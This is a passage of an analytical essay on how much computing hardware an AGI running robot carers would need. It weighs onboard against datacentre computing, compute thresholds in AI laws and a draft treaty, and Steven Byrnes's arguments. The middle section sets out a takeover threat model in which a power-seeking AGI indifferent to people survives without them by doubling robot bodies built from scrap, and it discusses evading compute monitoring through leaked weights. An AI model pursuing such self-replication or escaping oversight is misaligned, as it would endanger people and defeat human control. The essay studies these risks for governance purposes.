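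Whether robots use onboard computers or a shared datacentre affects when they break down more than how often. Suppose there are 10,000 robot carers, and any computer is out of action one day in 1,000. With onboard computers, about ten robots stop on a typical day, and neighbours or human carers can fill in. With one datacentre and no backup, all 10,000 stop together about once every three years. The average number of stopped robots is the same, but no town has 10,000 spare carers to replace them all at once. Taxis in San Francisco have already stalled because of a shared dependence.

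Robots that do their computing onboard can also fail together if they run the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although each did its own computing. Similarly, copies of an AGI could all misread the same tablet label, whether they run inside the robots or elsewhere.

### Why the amount of hardware matters

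Steven Byrnes gives four reasons to care how much hardware an AGI needs. They concern regulation, an AI's ability to survive without people, its cost, and the stock of existing chips.

Governments can monitor hardware most easily when it is scarce and easy to spot. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives similar reasons why verification could work: computing power is measurable, and few companies have enough of it. But gaming cards are common and easy to overlook. Byrnes notes that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. He argues that if one card can run an AGI, only something like totalitarian surveillance could control the technology.

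Inspectors almost certainly couldn't find every gaming PC, but governments can regulate products without tracking their chips. They could license robot carers, as they do cars, and hold makers liable for injuries. Governments would still lose the ability to find somebody running an AGI in secret, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

Byrnes questions whether an AI that wants power and doesn't care about people would need to keep them alive. Some argue that it would, because it would need them to run power stations and chip factories. Byrnes imagines an otherwise empty Earth with one AGI computer, a solar cell and one robot body. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling.

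The story depends heavily on how many chips each robot needs. Byrnes considers a case in which each one needs 10,000 datacentre chips. At about 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the first robot would need 13 megawatts, which would take around 30 hectares of solar panels. After ten doublings, the 1,024 robots would need more than ten million chips. He concludes that the story would basically not work in that case.

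If each robot needed only a gaming PC, the first robot could run on about 15 square metres of solar panels, with batteries for the night. The graphics cards sold by early 2023 would be enough for the number of robots to double nearly 17 times. In an intermediate case, where each robot needed five datacentre chips, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, one surviving datacentre with 10,000 chips could control 2,000 robots. Byrnes adds that one AGI might control several bodies if simpler software handled routine movements.

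The scenario would therefore fail if AGI needed a lot of hardware. Even if it needed little, the robots would still have to make motors, wiring and eventually new chips out of scrap, and Byrnes doesn't take up that debate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he still expects an AGI that could survive without people almost as soon as any AGI exists. He assumes that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies, so his prediction depends on both his low hardware estimate and the robots' ability to build what they need from scrap.

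At the rental price above, 10,000 chips would cost about $12,500 an hour. A drug company might pay that for an exceptional researcher, but nobody would pay it for help with washing. A human carer at $25 an hour costs as much as 20 chips. Some people think AGI will never matter because it will be too expensive to run. Byrnes argues that even if he has underestimated the hardware tenfold, a mind like John von Neumann's for $10 an hour would transform the world. His argument is strong if the system really is that capable.

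The last reason concerns a compute overhang, a stock of chips on which a newly invented AGI could run immediately. Some people would like AGI to be invented soon, while the stock is smaller, and the same reasoning supports slowing the growth in chips. If each AGI needs 10,000 chips, a country with a million chips can run only 100 of them, so slower growth would matter a great deal. Byrnes says that if a gaming card is enough, it is already too late for slower growth to help. He is right that it would no longer keep AGI out of private hands. But it would still limit the number of copies, which matters because a million AGIs could do much more than a thousand.

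### Two objections

Byrnes considers two objections, which he thinks apply mostly to his point about regulation. One is that larger systems will always be stronger. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AGI, a datacentre can run a far more capable system, so perhaps only the balance of power between careless individuals and responsible organisations matters.

He replies that powerful organisations may not use their AIs to protect everyone else. His example is gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When he wrote in 2023, governments had failed to ban it, despite the clever people and powerful institutions that might have helped. He adds that an AGI's ability to create a pandemic depends mainly on its own abilities, so a small AGI that could design a deadly virus could still do so if a cleverer system existed elsewhere.

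This reply is good but incomplete. How much damage a virus does depends partly on how fast other people can detect it and make a vaccine, and a stronger AI could help with both. Byrnes is in effect predicting that institutions will fail to prepare, which is plausible but not certain. The objection doesn't matter for Margaret, who needs a robot that can lift her safely, because a cleverer robot elsewhere doesn't make hers any worse.

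The other objection is that the first AGI will be so inefficient that it can barely run on the world's largest cluster, and that smaller ones will come later, when people already have trustworthy AGIs to advise them. Byrnes replies that researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or university might find a much more efficient method first. He also thinks people should plan now even if they will have such advisers later.

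The strongest general systems since 2023 have all come from companies with enormous datacentres, which supports the objection that the first AGI will run in a datacentre. But smaller versions may follow soon after. Small models have matched the leaders' benchmark scores after 6 to 12 months, while the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Even if an AGI took several times as long to shrink as a chatbot, rules for AGI in small machines might have to be ready before the first large AGI existed.

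### Why training and running come apart

Training takes a large amount of computing once, while running takes a smaller amount continuously. The two can be compared by dividing the computing used in training by the computing one copy uses in a year. Byrnes puts this ratio at about 20 for a human engineer, while Karnofsky puts it at several hundred million for AI.

A present model falls between the two. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a copy that wrote ten tokens a second all year would need:

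2 × 37 billion × 10 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That makes the ratio about 170,000. One suggested reason the human ratio is much lower is that a brain is large enough to benefit from millions of years of learning, but our ancestors died long before that. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the difference, partly because he thinks the brain's memory is too small.

If training an AGI took several hundred million times as much computing as running one for a year, few organisations could afford to train one, so governments could watch them all. But the same amount of computing could then run several hundred million copies for a year. If the ratio were 20, it could run only 20 copies, but almost anyone able to run an AGI could also train one. For example, if a gaming card could run it, 1,000 cards could train it in about a week, provided the work divided evenly. Byrnes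 leans towards this second possibility. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects tens of thousands of groups to be capable of such training once the method is known, and says that tracking the giant datacentres would be "only marginally helpful".

He also argues that the ratio matters less to governments than it seems. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train an AGI, someone would eventually leak its parameters. Other people could then retrain the leaked model for new purposes with far less computing.

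Overseeing training would still be important, because a government could require tests before thousands of copies exist. Scher and colleagues focus on training for a similar reason. They say that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments must control the running of models as well as training, which takes more invasive measures.

But overseeing only training wouldn't reveal a leaked copy or what a robot does in Margaret's bathroom. It can also lead to underestimating what a model can do when it reasons for longer after training. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from extra reasoning, though it says an old model probably couldn't make good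 use of 100,000 times more computing.

Using long reasoning to get around a training threshold is mainly practical in a datacentre, since a robot has only one computer and people waiting for it to act. A robot maker would benefit more from distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates what a model can do from the original training run, because a small model can acquire abilities from a large one.

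### Whether a robot's computer would cross a legal threshold

The main laws set their thresholds by the computation used to train a model, regardless of the machine that runs it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Most of its duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

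New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the bill originally covered smaller models distilled from large ones, which would have been relevant to robots. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, propose a treaty that would also require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100s. To compare chips, they multiply speed by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824, and Thor scores 1,035 × 4, or 4,140, so Thor counts as about a quarter of an H100.

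| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Threshold | One robot with a Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ | Not counted |
| California and New York laws | Operations used in training | 10²⁶ | Not counted |
| Draft treaty, speed | Chips in one place or working together | 16 H100s | Under 2% of the threshold |
| Draft treaty, memory | Chips in one place or working together | 1,280 GB | 10% of the threshold |
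| Draft treaty, training | Operations used in training | 10²² needs approval, 10²⁴ banned | Nightly learning is far below |

None of these rules would therefore apply to a robot's computer, though they might apply to the company that trained its model. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under a fifth of the EU threshold. The draft treaty would ban new training on that scale. If an AI could learn as a person does, 20 years of learning at Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 6 × 10²² operations. That is below every threshold in current law, but the draft treaty would require approval for it.

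Learning on the job would be even harder to catch. The overnight training described earlier takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so one robot would need 68 years of nightly training to reach the treaty's lowest threshold. If 25,000 robots pooled their experience to train a shared model, they could reach that threshold in one night.

Read literally, the treaty's memory threshold would require a care home with eleven robots to be monitored as though it were a datacentre, because eleven Thors have 1,408 gigabytes of memory between them. A single robot with enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro would also cross the threshold. Scher and colleagues want to allow safe uses such as self-driving cars, so negotiators would probably exempt care robots too.

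Scher and colleagues also acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now might take 10²⁴ in about four years. If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose restricting AI research as well. Their treaty might also fail if someone found a new method that used far less computing, as Byrnes expects.

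Other proposals would regulate large purchases and datacentres. Fudan University describes a US export rule under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need prior approval. A robot factory could easily order that many, so whether it needed approval could depend on whether the rule counted robot chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten says this plan would require chip factories, their customers and datacentres to register, and would eventually let either government halt the datacentres' chips remotely. Either government could then stop Margaret's carer if its AGI ran in a datacentre.

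The plan leaves consumer devices alone at first, because training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, governments might limit it or require chips that can't train AI. Millions of home robots would bring production closer to that threshold.

Proposals to regulate the models themselves could affect an onboard carer sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release. The *AI 2040* plan would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. A company that sold 10,000 carers with an onboard AGI would put 10,000 copies of the model's parameters in private homes. Encryption might protect them for a while, but if one owner extracted a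 copy and posted it online, anyone could download it, as with an open-weight model.
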